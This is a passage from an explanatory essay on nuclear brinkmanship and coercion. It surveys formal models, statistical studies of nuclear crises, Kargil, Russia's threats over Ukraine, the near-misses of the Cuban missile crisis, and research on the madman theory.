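Schram uses this to explain the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. The Soviet leaders knew the uprising might draw in the West, and instead of holding back they sent 30,000 troops to surround Budapest and crushed the revolution in about a week. The model fits, but Moscow had many other reasons to act quickly, such as the danger that the revolt would spread to its other satellites. Schram also leaves open the possibility that a large, fast attack is the most dangerous kind, for example because it gives leaders so little time to think, in which case the advice to be decisive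 would be bad.

In his model, more nuclear risk means fewer wars, but some wars are avoided because the defender lets the challenger take what it wants. In his terms that is a failure of deterrence, although it would look like peace in statistics on war.

### Do bigger arsenals win crises?

Resolve is hard to observe, so researchers testing these theories have mostly counted things that are easier to see, such as warheads and outcomes. Warheads might matter because a larger arsenal could destroy more of the enemy's weapons before they are launched, which would make disaster less damaging and so raise the side's critical risk. If the side that valued disaster at −990 could reduce the loss to 390, its critical risk would rise from 2 to 5 per cent, the same as its opponent's. Its arsenal would have to prevent about three fifths of the damage just to make up for the fact that the opponent minds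 yielding more.

In a similar analysis of missile defences, Powell found that they would make a small nuclear state only modestly more likely to back down, unless the defences were very good. They would also probably increase the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting the United States, because a better-protected United States would push harder. Even a few weapons getting through would be terrible. Powell cites an estimate that a 20-kiloton bomb on a sparsely populated city without civil defence would kill 40,000 people and injure as many again. He therefore expects a small nuclear state to deter the United States from overthrowing its government, whatever the difference in arsenals, because the government cares far more about its own survival than the United States does about removing it.

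In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that the size of nuclear arsenals matters. He studied 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which nuclear-armed states faced each other. He paired the participants and counted each pair once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. The side with more warheads achieved its basic goals in 14 of 26 cases (54 per cent), and the side with fewer did so in 4 of 26 (15 per cent). The advantage remained when he controlled for conventional strength and for how states get into crises. He also found some evidence that the side with more at stake does better.

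*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, appeared in the same journal issue and reached the opposite conclusion. They studied more than 200 compellent threats made by nuclear and non-nuclear states between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear states got their way about one time in five, and the others about one time in three. After adjusting for other differences, they found that nuclear weapons made a threat no more likely to succeed. Their explanation is that compellence works best when the threatener could simply take what it wants, or could punish the target without much harm to itself, and nuclear weapons are good for neither. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, an announcement for a debate about their later book, adds that nuclear states are as likely as others to make concessions in high-stakes confrontations, though the weapons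 remain "extremely useful for deterrence".

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, and their results could both be true. Kroenig asked which of two nuclear-armed states does better in a crisis, whether it is trying to change something or to keep it. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state compel another to change its behavior. Many of the threats they studied were against states without nuclear weapons, so the two sides were not competing over the risk of a shared disaster. When a nuclear state fails to frighten a non-nuclear one, that is some evidence about whether anyone expects it to use the bomb, but very little about who would quit first on Schelling's slope.

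Kroenig's result rests on less evidence than its 52 observations suggest. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that he counts every confrontation twice, once from each side, even though one side's victory usually settles the other's defeat. Several pairs can also come from the same crisis, so there are only 20 separate events. With so few, a handful of judgements about who won can change the result, and some of those judgements are hard. The Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, could be scored as a win for either side or for both, because each got what it most needed. East Germany stopped its citizens from leaving by building the Wall, and the Western powers kept West Berlin.

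Sechser and Fuhrmann's data have a different weakness. A state in a very strong position may not need to threaten anyone, because weaker states concede before it asks. Suppose a nuclear power has 100 disputes with its neighbours, who concede in 70 of them before it makes a threat. It makes open threats in the other 30 and succeeds in 6. Its recorded success rate is 20 per cent, though it got its way in 76 of the 100 disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, but a statistical correction can only use recorded information, and concessions made without a demand leave little evidence.

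The same problem follows from Powell's theory. If crises happen only when the balance of resolve is unclear, Kroenig's data contain only crises in which superiority had not already settled the matter. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists selection effects among the field's main difficulties, along with choosing cases and working out what would have happened otherwise. Historians also joined the argument. Good Authority's *What new academic research can teach us about nuclear weapons* introduced a round of discussion that began with an essay about the two 2013 articles, and criticized the relative isolation in which statistical and archival studies of nuclear weapons had developed. Archives can at least add evidence of what leaders thought they were risking, which is missing from warhead counts.

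### Kargil

One of Kroenig's 20 crises turned into a war between two nuclear-armed states. In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil, above an important Indian supply road. India fought to retake the posts with infantry, a great deal of artillery and, from late May, its air force, but the government ordered its forces not to cross the line. By July India had retaken much of the high ground. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington, met President Clinton and agreed to a withdrawal.

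The war fits the stability–instability paradox well. Pakistan seized a small amount of territory, apparently expecting India to hesitate to start a big war over it. India could have attacked elsewhere along the border, where its larger army would have counted for more, but it chose a bloody uphill fight on a narrow front. Powell's 2015 model predicts this restraint, as Schram acknowledges.

It is much harder to say why Pakistan lost the contest. India was trying to recover positions it had held, so it probably had more resolve. It also had a stronger army, and its restraint brought it foreign support, including from the United States. Any of these could explain the result, and we can't tell from a single case how much each mattered. It is also unclear how much fear of nuclear war influenced India's decision not to cross the line, since staying behind it also helped India diplomatically.

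In May 2025, India and Pakistan went beyond the limits they had kept to in 1999. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets deep inside Pakistan, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days before agreeing to stop. The fighting was wider than at Kargil and far shorter, which is closer to Schram's account than to Powell's.

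### Russia's threats over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned outsiders not to interfere, and three days later he ordered a higher state of readiness for Russia's nuclear forces. That September, as Russia prepared to annex four Ukrainian regions, he said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that he was not bluffing.

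Russia's threats had several purposes and succeeded at some more than others. No NATO country sent its army to fight Russia or tried to close Ukraine's skies to Russian aircraft, but the threats may not have been the reason. President Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine in December 2021, before the invasion, and the prospect of a conventional war with Russia would have been reason enough to stay out. The threats may have had more effect on decisions about which weapons to send, since Western governments spent months debating whether each new kind was too provocative.

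Russia's threats did badly as compellence. Ukraine did not surrender, and its supporters kept arming it, sending long-range rocket launchers in 2022, Western tanks in 2023 and F-16 fighters in 2024. Ukrainian troops retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, weeks after Russia had declared it Russian territory, and invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. In November 2024, after Washington let Ukraine fire American missiles deeper into Russia, Moscow loosened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new type of ballistic missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro, but Ukraine's supporters continued to supply it.

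This fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding well. It also looks like salami tactics in reverse, with the defender's supporters taking the small steps. Most of Putin's threats concerned something he would *decide* to do, so each line that Ukraine crossed without punishment made the next threat easier to doubt. Bell and Hiim (2024) present the lessons of the war as old ones in *Ukraine and Nuclear Weapons*.

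But the threats may look like failures only because the risk they created didn't lead to nuclear use. In October 2022 Biden said that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis, and his government planned for possible Russian nuclear use. If the West ran a risk of several per cent that autumn and nothing happened, the record looks the same as if there had been no risk.

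### Why survival is weak evidence

None of the 20 crises in Kroenig's data ended in nuclear war. If each had carried an independent 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of all 20 ending safely would have been 82 per cent. At 3 per cent each it would have been 54 per cent, and at 5 per cent each, 36 per cent, so the safe record would not be very surprising at any of these risk levels. Even at 13 per cent per crisis, the chance would have been about 6 per cent.

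The good record is still some evidence that the risk is low. Someone who began with equal confidence in a risk of 1 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent should now put about 70 per cent on the lower figure. But the difference matters greatly to a government deciding whether to start the next crisis. With the values in the first example of this section, it should be willing to run a risk of 1 per cent for a sure victory but should refuse one of 5 per cent, and the record doesn't show which of the two it faces. The sample is also biased towards crises that ended safely, because fewer people would have survived a general nuclear war to study it.

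Averaging over crises also hides differences between them. Powell quotes Betts's observation that the comforting view of Cold War deterrence comes mostly from the years after 1962, when the superpowers had already learned over Berlin and Cuba how far they could push each other. Before then the balance of resolve was much less clear, and in Powell's model crises are most dangerous when that balance is unclear. He warns that the calmer later years may be a poor guide to a confrontation with a new nuclear state, or between two of them, because the rivals would first have to go through an uncertain period like the one before 1962.

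## Where does the chance come from if a leader still decides?

Schelling's two climbers can die because one of them slips, which requires no decision. A nuclear war can't start without a decision unless a machine launches the weapons. If a warship sinks or a border post comes under fire in a crisis, each government can still choose how to respond. Even if a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, general war begins only when somebody decides to reply with more of them. A leader who would rather lose the dispute than lose his country will stop before that. If both leaders have this preference and each knows the other does, no number of accidents will cause a war, and a threat to risk war is no more credible than a threat to start one deliberately.

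Powell made this objection in 1985. He distinguished crises in which leaders can't control escalation from those in which they can, and argued that secure forces on both sides put leaders in control. Striking first gains nothing if the victim can still retaliate, so a limited exchange will stay limited as long as both leaders are rational. Pauly and McDermott, two political scientists who later tried to answer him, quote his claim that Schelling's threat "relies on a particular irrational act". He found that act implausible, so he concluded that there was "nothing to be left to chance". Powell's formal models of crises mostly take a growing risk as given, so they don't answer the objection.

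The chance that a confrontation ends in disaster is roughly the chance of a serious incident multiplied by the chance that a leader answers it with all-out war. If those chances are 10 per cent and 5 per cent, the risk is 0.5 per cent, which was just enough to deter the target in the earlier example of a lottery threat. If leaders are certain to hold back, the risk is zero even if there is an incident every day. Sending more ships and putting more bombers on alert may raise only the chance of an incident.

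The historian Marc Trachtenberg had a different reason to doubt that wars begin because statesmen lose control. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable from the scholarly forum H-Diplo, discusses his study of July 1914, the case on which much of the theory of accidental war rests. Trachtenberg found little evidence for the usual story that the powers' mobilization plans forced their governments into the First World War. He thought that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to prevent the war after weeks of strain, and he called this "only an abdication of control". Other historians dispute his reading. Trachtenberg also worried that talk of great impersonal forces lets politicians escape blame for their choices.

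Trachtenberg's account is less damaging to Schelling's argument than it first seems. An opponent in 1914 had as much reason to fear a chancellor who might give up on preventing war as one who might lose control. But Bethmann could hope to win his war, so his "leap into the dark" is weak evidence that a leader would do the same if he knew the war would be disastrous.

### Three ways for a choice to go wrong

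Pauly and McDermott accept that leaders still decide. They answer Powell that nobody can be sure how a frightened or angry leader will decide, so the second number in the calculation isn't zero.

Pauly and McDermott present this as a correction to Schelling, who in their view made brinkmanship depend on taking the decision away from human beings. That is a little unfair to him. He wrote only that the final decision is "not altogether" under the threatener's control, in a passage Weiner quotes in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*. In the roundtable, the political scientist Janice Gross Stein quotes another line of his about the enemy: "we may surprise him for the same reason that we may surprise ourselves". Pauly and McDermott add an explanation of why leaders might surprise themselves, a question Schelling mostly left alone.

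Pauly and McDermott's first mechanism is accidents, which a leader can make more likely by raising alert levels, moving forces close to the enemy, or letting pilots "buzz" foreign aircraft. Schelling considered buzzing the purest real example of his threat. Pauly and McDermott replace his image of a curved slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and then has to decide whether to climb back up or go further down. An accident matters because it forces a decision that nobody had planned to make, usually in a hurry. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and an American cruiser shot down an Iranian one in 1988, and neither led to war.

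The second mechanism is a failure of self-control, sometimes caused by emotion. Psychologists have found that anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, whereas fear makes them more cautious. Governments sometimes invoke anger in their threats. During the 1973 Middle East war, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Henry Kissinger that in Moscow "they have become so angry, they want troops". In 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq that if it used chemical or biological weapons, the American people would demand vengeance.

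Pauly and McDermott put false alarms and misread intentions under the same heading, although these can affect a perfectly calm leader. This seems to be their best reply to Powell, who assumes that leaders know what is happening. A leader who would retaliate against a real nuclear attack, as most people expect, may also retaliate when radar mistakenly shows one, even if he is neither mad nor reckless.

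Weiner's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the warning system showed five American missiles. He judged it a false alarm. Weiner thinks another officer would probably have reported an attack and so started a nuclear war. It is plausible that another officer would have reported an attack, but his superiors would still have had to believe the report and order a launch.

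The third mechanism is a leader's limited control over other people. Subordinates may act without orders, as Indian commanders in Kashmir have done when starting skirmishes with Pakistani troops. In 1944 the head of Britain's bomber force, Arthur Harris, kept bombing German cities after his superior told him to concentrate on oil and transport. Leaders also cannot control the enemy. Even a government that fully controls its own forces may unknowingly cross a line that matters to the enemy, who then decides how to respond.

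### Why this differs from acting mad

In the madman strategy, a leader who is in control pretends that he isn't. If the target sees through the act, as North Vietnam's leaders did with President Nixon's, the threat no longer works. Pauly and McDermott instead describe a leader with an ordinary temper and ordinary blind spots, who may well overestimate how much he controls. The target can believe in these weaknesses without any act because it shares them.

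A threat also works only if giving in makes the target safe, and a real madman might attack anyway. A leader who is dangerous mainly under the pressure of a confrontation can offer the target a way out, because ending the confrontation removes the pressure. Pauly and McDermott suggest that what is missing is trust, which builds slowly and can be lost at once, but they admit in the roundtable that they have not solved this problem.

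A leader who can't fully control his forces may be unable to keep a promise of safety to an enemy who gives in. In 1757 the French general Montcalm besieged a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York State. He warned the defenders that once his cannon opened fire he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered in return for a safe retreat. The allies had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder, which the terms denied them. As he had warned, Montcalm couldn't restrain them, and they attacked the retreating column, causing dozens of casualties.

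### Does fallibility give anyone leverage?

The roundtable's three commentators liked the article but doubted parts of it. Marika Landau-Wells pointed out that coercion depends less on a threatener's actual temper than on what the target believes about it, and that the two sides may imagine quite different routes to war. She also thought Pauly and McDermott followed Schelling's analogy of roped climbers too closely. Climbers roped together don't usually begin as enemies, so the analogy leaves out the history of hostility that a psychological theory ought to explain.

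Joshua Rovner made the more damaging criticism, using the article's own evidence. Pauly and McDermott cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to see an adversary as more united and disciplined than it is. Rovner infers that a state with a reputation for competence will struggle to frighten anyone with the prospect of accidents. In the calculation above, the threat fails if the target thinks a serious incident is half as likely as it really is, because the target then puts the risk at only 0.25 per cent.

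The same bias also makes an accident more dangerous, because the target will probably mistake it for a deliberate attack and be more inclined to hit back. The threatener therefore gets less leverage than the true risk should give, and war becomes more likely.

Rovner adds that a government that talks about accidents and unruly subordinates may be showing that it is afraid to make a clear threat. He notes that leaders have repeatedly backed away from using nuclear weapons over almost eight decades. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, reportedly turned pale when he saw estimates of what a nuclear war in Europe would do. Rovner suggests that threats that leave something to chance may neither coerce anyone nor be very dangerous.

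Stein, by contrast, thinks that people sometimes discover their preferences only by acting, so a leader may not know where his own red lines are. She asks for more detail about when each emotion takes over. A sudden collapse on the battlefield, for example, is more likely to cause panic than a slow war of attrition, and panic can lead a government either to negotiate or to escalate. She doesn't regard Russia's threats over Ukraine as a fair test of Schelling, because when she wrote in 2023 they had been only verbal and Moscow had not given up any control over its weapons.

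In their reply, Pauly and McDermott agreed in principle that psychology can weaken coercion as well as explain it, but thought the net effect was still unclear. They conceded that arguing through Schelling's analogies may have constrained them. Because there have been only one nuclear war and about twenty nuclear crises to study, they proposed to collect new evidence from experiments, interviews and wargames.

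Research on these threats has shown, I think convincingly to most readers, that rational calculation can't guarantee a safe outcome. It is much less certain that a government can use that fact to deter an opponent. Leaders may escalate out of anger or concede out of fear, and unless someone can predict which will prevail, the theory fits any outcome.

### Four incidents in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual test case, and both sides of this argument draw on it. Three of its most dangerous incidents happened on the same day, 27 October.

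An American U-2 spy plane got lost on a flight towards the North Pole and flew over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters to bring it home. Under standard alert procedures, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The two groups never met. If they had, the pilots could have held their fire, and if an American pilot had fired, Khrushchev could still have declined to treat one explosion as the start of a war. The next day he complained to Kennedy that the Soviet side could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

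Over Cuba, Soviet officers shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission and killed its pilot. They could have waited for their superiors to answer. Kennedy's advisers had already agreed in principle to bomb an anti-aircraft site if this happened, and they largely assumed that Moscow had ordered the shooting, much as Jervis would expect. Kennedy put off the reprisal. Of the four incidents, this one best supports Powell and Trachtenberg, because the provocation occurred by something like chance and Kennedy then chose not to escalate.

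American warning radars, which the military had hurriedly turned to face south, also produced false alarms. On 28 October one station reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Tampa, Florida. No explosion occurred at the predicted time, and the operators traced the report to a mix-up involving a test tape. The officers who received the warning could have questioned it, and Kennedy could have refused to act on it, but they would have had only minutes to decide.

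In the fourth incident, on 27 October, American destroyers were dropping small practice charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew were suffering from heat and foul air and couldn't tell whether war had begun. According to one officer's recollection decades later, the captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, helped calm him down. Other accounts differ about how close they came to firing. If this recollection is broadly right, only a few exhausted men in the submarine could have stopped the first shot, and Kennedy and Khrushchev could have stopped further escalation only after a nuclear explosion at sea.

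Somebody could still say no in every case, so the incidents don't support the idea of a war that starts without anyone's decision. But that person was often not the leader, and luck partly determined who it was. Weiner follows the scholar Benoît Pelopidas in crediting luck, more than skilful control, for the absence of nuclear war. Luck and control are hard to separate in the submarine incident, because Arkhipov's judgement may have mattered but he was there by luck.

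Pauly and McDermott write that such incidents made the crisis seem to be slipping out of control, and that Khrushchev proved less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk. But only some of the incidents can have influenced him. Both governments soon knew about the two U-2s, but the radar alarm was an internal American matter, and Washington didn't know about the torpedo. Weiner notes that Kennedy and his advisers also didn't understand that nuclear weapons in Cuba were already usable. Those weapons made an American invasion far more dangerous than Washington realized, so the added danger couldn't deter American leaders.

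### Creating the risk on purpose

A leader can answer Powell's objection most directly by giving the decision to someone else. Pre-delegation does this by authorizing military commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances without a further order. The target then has to consider many people's judgement instead of one person's.

Suppose 100 commanders have this authority, and each has one chance in 1,000 of using it wrongly during a crisis. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.5 per cent. With ten commanders it is about 1 per cent. Even a completely rational leader may face this risk. But each officer must also make a choice, so Powell's question still applies, but to the officers. An officer who has lost contact with his capital and expects to lose his weapons may find it harder to hold back than a president would.

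Pauly and McDermott argue that delegated authority, mobile weapons and a lack of coded locks suit brinkmanship, but observe that leaders have generally resisted loosening control in this way. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower secretly gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, mainly so that they could retaliate if an attack cut them off from him. The arrangement carried a risk of unauthorized or mistaken use, but its secrecy limited its value as a threat. The Kennedy administration then began putting coded locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe.

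Limited war creates risk by leaving the next choice to the enemy. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy wrote to General Lauris Norstad, NATO's military commander, that the Soviet leaders would not believe in the nuclear deterrent unless NATO was ready to fight at a lower level first. The steps he described included air operations and, later, "selective nuclear attacks" meant mainly to demonstrate will. He acknowledged that the allies would only partly control the timing and scale of nuclear use, and that their actions might provoke an unrestrained pre-emptive attack.

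Landau-Wells doubts that limited nuclear war belongs in the theory. In her view, a state that uses a nuclear weapon first must already think the other side almost certain not to reply with an all-out attack, so coercion has failed by then. But Kennedy's letter suggests that a government can regard an all-out reply as a real possibility and still consider the step worth taking, which is what Schelling had in mind. The letter does not establish whether Kennedy would have taken that step.

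Sechser and Fuhrmann, who are sceptical about nuclear compellence, have written of a "brinkmanship myth", arguing that leaders in a crisis try to keep control. Pauly and McDermott reply that chance can remain even when leaders try to control events, but their own policy advice would reduce it. *Don't Be So Confident in Nuclear Decision-Making* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) proposes that more than one person should have to authorize nuclear use, and that political leaders should follow checklists as launch officers do. If each of the 100 commanders needed the consent of a second officer who was equally unlikely to err, and their errors were independent, the risk would fall from 9.5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. It would fall by less in practice, since the same false report can mislead both officers. The reform would make a crisis much safer, but it would also remove most of the risk that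 a threatener hoped to exploit.

If a government can remove the danger whenever it likes without backing down, its threat is a bluff, because its opponent can expect it to remove the danger before disaster strikes. If it can't remove the danger, it may end up in a war it never chose. Kennedy's blockade came fairly close to what Schelling wanted, because Kennedy could lift it but couldn't guarantee that every officer enforcing it or trying to get past it would behave sensibly. Backing down helps only if the people holding the weapons hear of the decision in time, and Moscow couldn't count on reaching the submarine B-59 while it was hiding from the destroyers.

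## Does it help to seem irrational?

A leader who won't hand nuclear decisions to junior officers can instead try to make the target doubt the leader's judgement. Strategists use the term "rationality of irrationality" for the idea that in some kinds of bargaining a person does better by being, or seeming, less than rational. The idea is much older than nuclear weapons. Machiavelli wrote that "at times it is a very wise thing to simulate madness".

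Ellsberg applied the idea to the nuclear age in "The Political Uses of Madness", a public lecture in Boston on 26 March 1959. The American political scientist Roseanne McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, calls the lecture the first and most complete statement of the idea. A crisis over Berlin was under way at the time, and in another lecture in the series, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin*, he argued that each side had to threaten the other into a corner without committing itself to fight.

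Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who makes a demand and threatens war. If war would be terrible for both sides, the target won't believe a sane blackmailer but may believe one who is "convincingly mad". One of the two ways he described to be convincing is to be unpredictable, so that the target thinks "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything". That would be more than enough in the earlier worked example, where a 0.5% chance of disaster deterred a target that stood to gain 1 by defiance and lose 199 in the disaster.

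The other way is to have abnormal payoffs. This blackmailer is consistent and even rational, but he doesn't mind war, or will accept nothing short of total victory. The threatener in the worked example lost 1 by giving in and 201 in the disaster, so his threat was hard to believe. A man who would rather have the disaster than give in doesn't have this problem. Schelling would call his threat a warning, because it only states what he would want to do anyway. If such a man would certainly go to war, a one in 200 chance that the blackmailer is like this is enough to deter the target. Ellsberg used Hitler as an example of both ways. He thought Hitler relied on unpredictability when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and on abnormal payoffs when he demanded the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938.

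Schelling, who did not distinguish kinds of madness, similarly wrote that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations". His examples include mental patients who get their way by threatening to hurt themselves and an anarchist whom others leave alone because they believe he would blow himself up.

Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, popularised the phrase "rationality of irrationality". His best-known illustration is a driver in a game of Chicken who gets into the car drunk, puts on very dark glasses and, once he is going fast, throws the steering wheel out of the window. Only the drunkenness has much to do with irrationality. The glasses stop the driver from seeing what his opponent does, and a sober driver could also commit himself by throwing away the wheel.

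Ellsberg later insisted that he had not been giving advice. He wrote in his memoirs that he had never thought the strategy would appeal to an American leader, "nor be remotely advisable under any circumstances", and he told McManus in an email that he had meant to warn Americans how their adversaries might behave. In the lecture itself, though, he had argued that madness could help leaders "on either side of the bargaining table". President Nixon, who reportedly coined the name "Madman Theory", may never have heard of the lecture, and Ellsberg didn't believe he had influenced him.

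### Doubt about a person instead of events

A target can think that Schelling's climber is perfectly sane and still be afraid of falling. In a madman strategy, by contrast, the danger depends on the leader's character, which the target can learn about by watching him.

Suppose the target thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the leader is mad, and that a mad leader would start a war one time in five when defied, while a sane one never would. Defying him then carries a 1 per cent risk of war, twice what is needed to deter the target in the worked example. But if other states defy him four times and nothing happens, the target should lower its estimate that he is mad to about 2.1 per cent. The risk of defying him is then about 0.4 per cent, which no longer deters the target. A leader who relies on seeming mad must therefore occasionally do something mad to maintain his reputation. Schelling's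 roulette wheel, by contrast, is as dangerous on the fifth day as on the first if everyone knows its odds.

A mad leader, unlike a climber at the brink, may also remain dangerous after the target gives in. Let *c* be the risk of disaster if the target complies and *p* the risk if it defies. With *g* and *h* as before, complying is at least as good when

*p* ≥ (*g* + *ch*)/(*g* + *h*).

With *g* at 1 and *h* at 199, the lower limit is 0.5 per cent if complying carries no risk, but about 1.5 per cent if complying carries a risk of 1 per cent. Defiance has to add about half a percentage point to the risk the target would face by complying. Ellsberg's phrase about a blackmailer who might do *anything* is a little careless, because a target that faces the same 1 per cent chance of attack whether or not it complies has no reason to give in.

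### Four kinds of perceived madness

McManus built her classification around this problem. It covers how opponents expect a leader to decide, whatever his real mental state. They may think he weighs consequences rationally but has extreme preferences, such as very little aversion to war, a very strong desire for the prize or a very high tolerance of risk. Or they may think he sometimes doesn't weigh consequences at all, for instance because he acts in anger. Either kind of madness can be situational, meaning limited to certain issues or provocations, or dispositional, meaning it is part of his character and could appear in any situation.

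| | Extreme preferences | Failure to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational** | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | Potentially helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59 |
| **Dispositional** | Harmful: Saddam Hussein before the 2003 invasion | Harmful: Muammar al-Qaddafi in the 1980s |

Extreme preferences on a single issue help most, she argues, because they make both the threat and the promise believable. The target expects war if it refuses, and expects to be left alone if it agrees, because the leader cares less about everything else. A leader known for his temper is less certain to punish refusal. An opponent willing to run a 5 per cent risk of war will defy a leader who has a 2 per cent chance of losing his temper and going to war, but may well yield to one who is sure to fight.

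If the target thinks the leader is extreme about everything, it expects another demand after this one and may prefer to fight at once, before he gets stronger. McManus cites a model she developed with Andrew Kydd in which a state that would suffer little from war can have *more* trouble getting its way peacefully, because it could still attack after the target concedes.

McManus's example of success is Hitler. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, called him "half mad" in early September 1938, then met him and told the cabinet that he showed no signs of insanity. British officials did think his sense of values was abnormal. Chamberlain was certain that refusing Hitler the Sudetenland would mean war. Hitler also assured him that it was his last territorial ambition in Europe, and Chamberlain repeatedly told colleagues that Hitler wanted to unite Germans, not to rule other peoples.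 McManus allows that Chamberlain may have exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win their approval. Later events support her argument at least as well as the crisis itself. In March 1939 Hitler occupied the Czech lands, where few Germans lived, and within weeks Britain promised to help defend Poland.

In 1956 Dulles told the National Security Council that Khrushchev was often drunk and "essentially emotional", unlike the chess players who had led the Soviet Union before him. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months before he would sign away their access rights to West Berlin. Western officials doubted that he would choose war deliberately, but some feared he might start one on impulse. The British were ready to recognise East Germany and negotiate a new access agreement. Eisenhower accepted some risk and refused to give way, and Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September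 1959. By then several American officials, including Vice President Nixon, had decided that his outbursts were an act.

British intelligence judged Saddam Hussein to be "a judicious political calculator" with a distorted view of costs and an endless appetite for power. President Clinton's administration thought it could contain him. Officials under President George W. Bush concluded that leaving him in power was unsafe, so readmitting weapons inspectors in late 2002 didn't save him. Ronald Reagan's government regarded Libya's leader, Qaddafi, as liable to lash out for no reason. In 1986 it bombed targets that included the barracks where he lived, and the White House prepared a statement that would have called his death "a fortunate by-product". He survived and ruled for another 25 years.

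These four cases are weak evidence. Germany and the Soviet Union were formidable military powers, while Iraq and Libya were far weaker than the United States, so military strength would predict the same pattern as McManus's classification. She replies that Washington would have tolerated more from Saddam and Qaddafi if it had thought them sane. That is plausible, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Of the four leaders, only Hitler got what he wanted. Some of the evidence about Saddam also comes from memoirs by officials who had to justify the invasion, and a government that has already decided on war has a strong reason to describe its enemy as beyond persuasion.

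### Nixon's attempt

Nixon tried to seem irrational himself ten years after seeing through Khrushchev's act. He reportedly told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. His people would let slip that they couldn't restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would then be in Paris within two days "begging for peace".

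In October 1969 Nixon raised the alert level of some American nuclear forces, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pushing its North Vietnamese allies to negotiate. The war did not end on American terms. According to *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025), Moscow eventually noticed the alert but couldn't work out what it was for. Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders connected it with their border conflict with China.

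Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge use Nixon's alert to illustrate one of three problems they found in a 2020 study of madman strategies. When a leader behaves erratically, others struggle to tell what he wants. Any wordless signal can be unclear in this way, but a madman has more trouble clarifying his, because calmly stating exactly what he wants and what would satisfy him makes him look sane. Nixon also couldn't explain the alert openly, because he was keeping it secret from the American public. Nuclear forces on alert carry some danger of accident, so he may have created a little of Schelling's kind of risk. But that risk gave him no leverage while Moscow didn't know what it had to do to end the alert.

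Their other two problems are being believed and reassuring the opponent, and the more thoroughly a leader solves the first, the worse he makes the second. Foreign governments form a view of a leader early in his tenure, so to convince them he is mad, he has to be consistently erratic and careless of the consequences. Yet a leader who keeps changing his demands or breaking his word gives nobody a reason to concede. Seitz and Talmadge borrow an illustration from Reid Pauly, who co-wrote the work on self-control in crises discussed earlier. If a police officer tells you to stop or she will shoot, you stop. If she adds that she may shoot you anyway, you have less reason to stop.

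An article in Fortune (2026) nearly disagrees with them about consistency. It argues that the pose works only when it is exceptional, and that Nixon could seem dangerous because the American system normally looked restrained. It also suggests that he relied on cautious Soviet leaders and on staying ambiguous, without everyone dissecting his behaviour in public. McManus advises a compromise: a leader should show that his volatility has limits and stop telling people that he is using the Madman Theory.

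### Reputations for madness

McManus (2021), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, tested the idea by measuring leaders' reputations for madness from news reports. She examined how often other states started military disputes with leaders with this reputation, using 62,384 observations that each paired two leaders in a particular year. She also examined how often the targets responded with military action when such leaders started disputes, using 759 disputes.

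A coding error affected the main results, and McManus (2020) published corrected figures. The table converts these figures into rough probabilities, starting from the average in each dataset and changing only the leader's reputation.

| Leader's reputation for madness | Chance per year that a given state starts a dispute with the leader's country | Chance that the target fights back when the leader starts a dispute |
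|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 42% |
| Slight | 1.1% | 35% |
| Strong | 6% | 59% |

Leaders with a strong reputation for madness are much worse at deterring others. This result holds in almost every variation McManus tried, including when she adjusts for how many disputes the leader has recently started. She needs that adjustment because journalists are likely to call a belligerent leader mad, and his neighbours may attack him for his belligerence rather than for his reputation. The adjustment can't fully separate the two. Saddam Hussein also appears in 12 of the 20 most influential observations, so the finding is partly about him.

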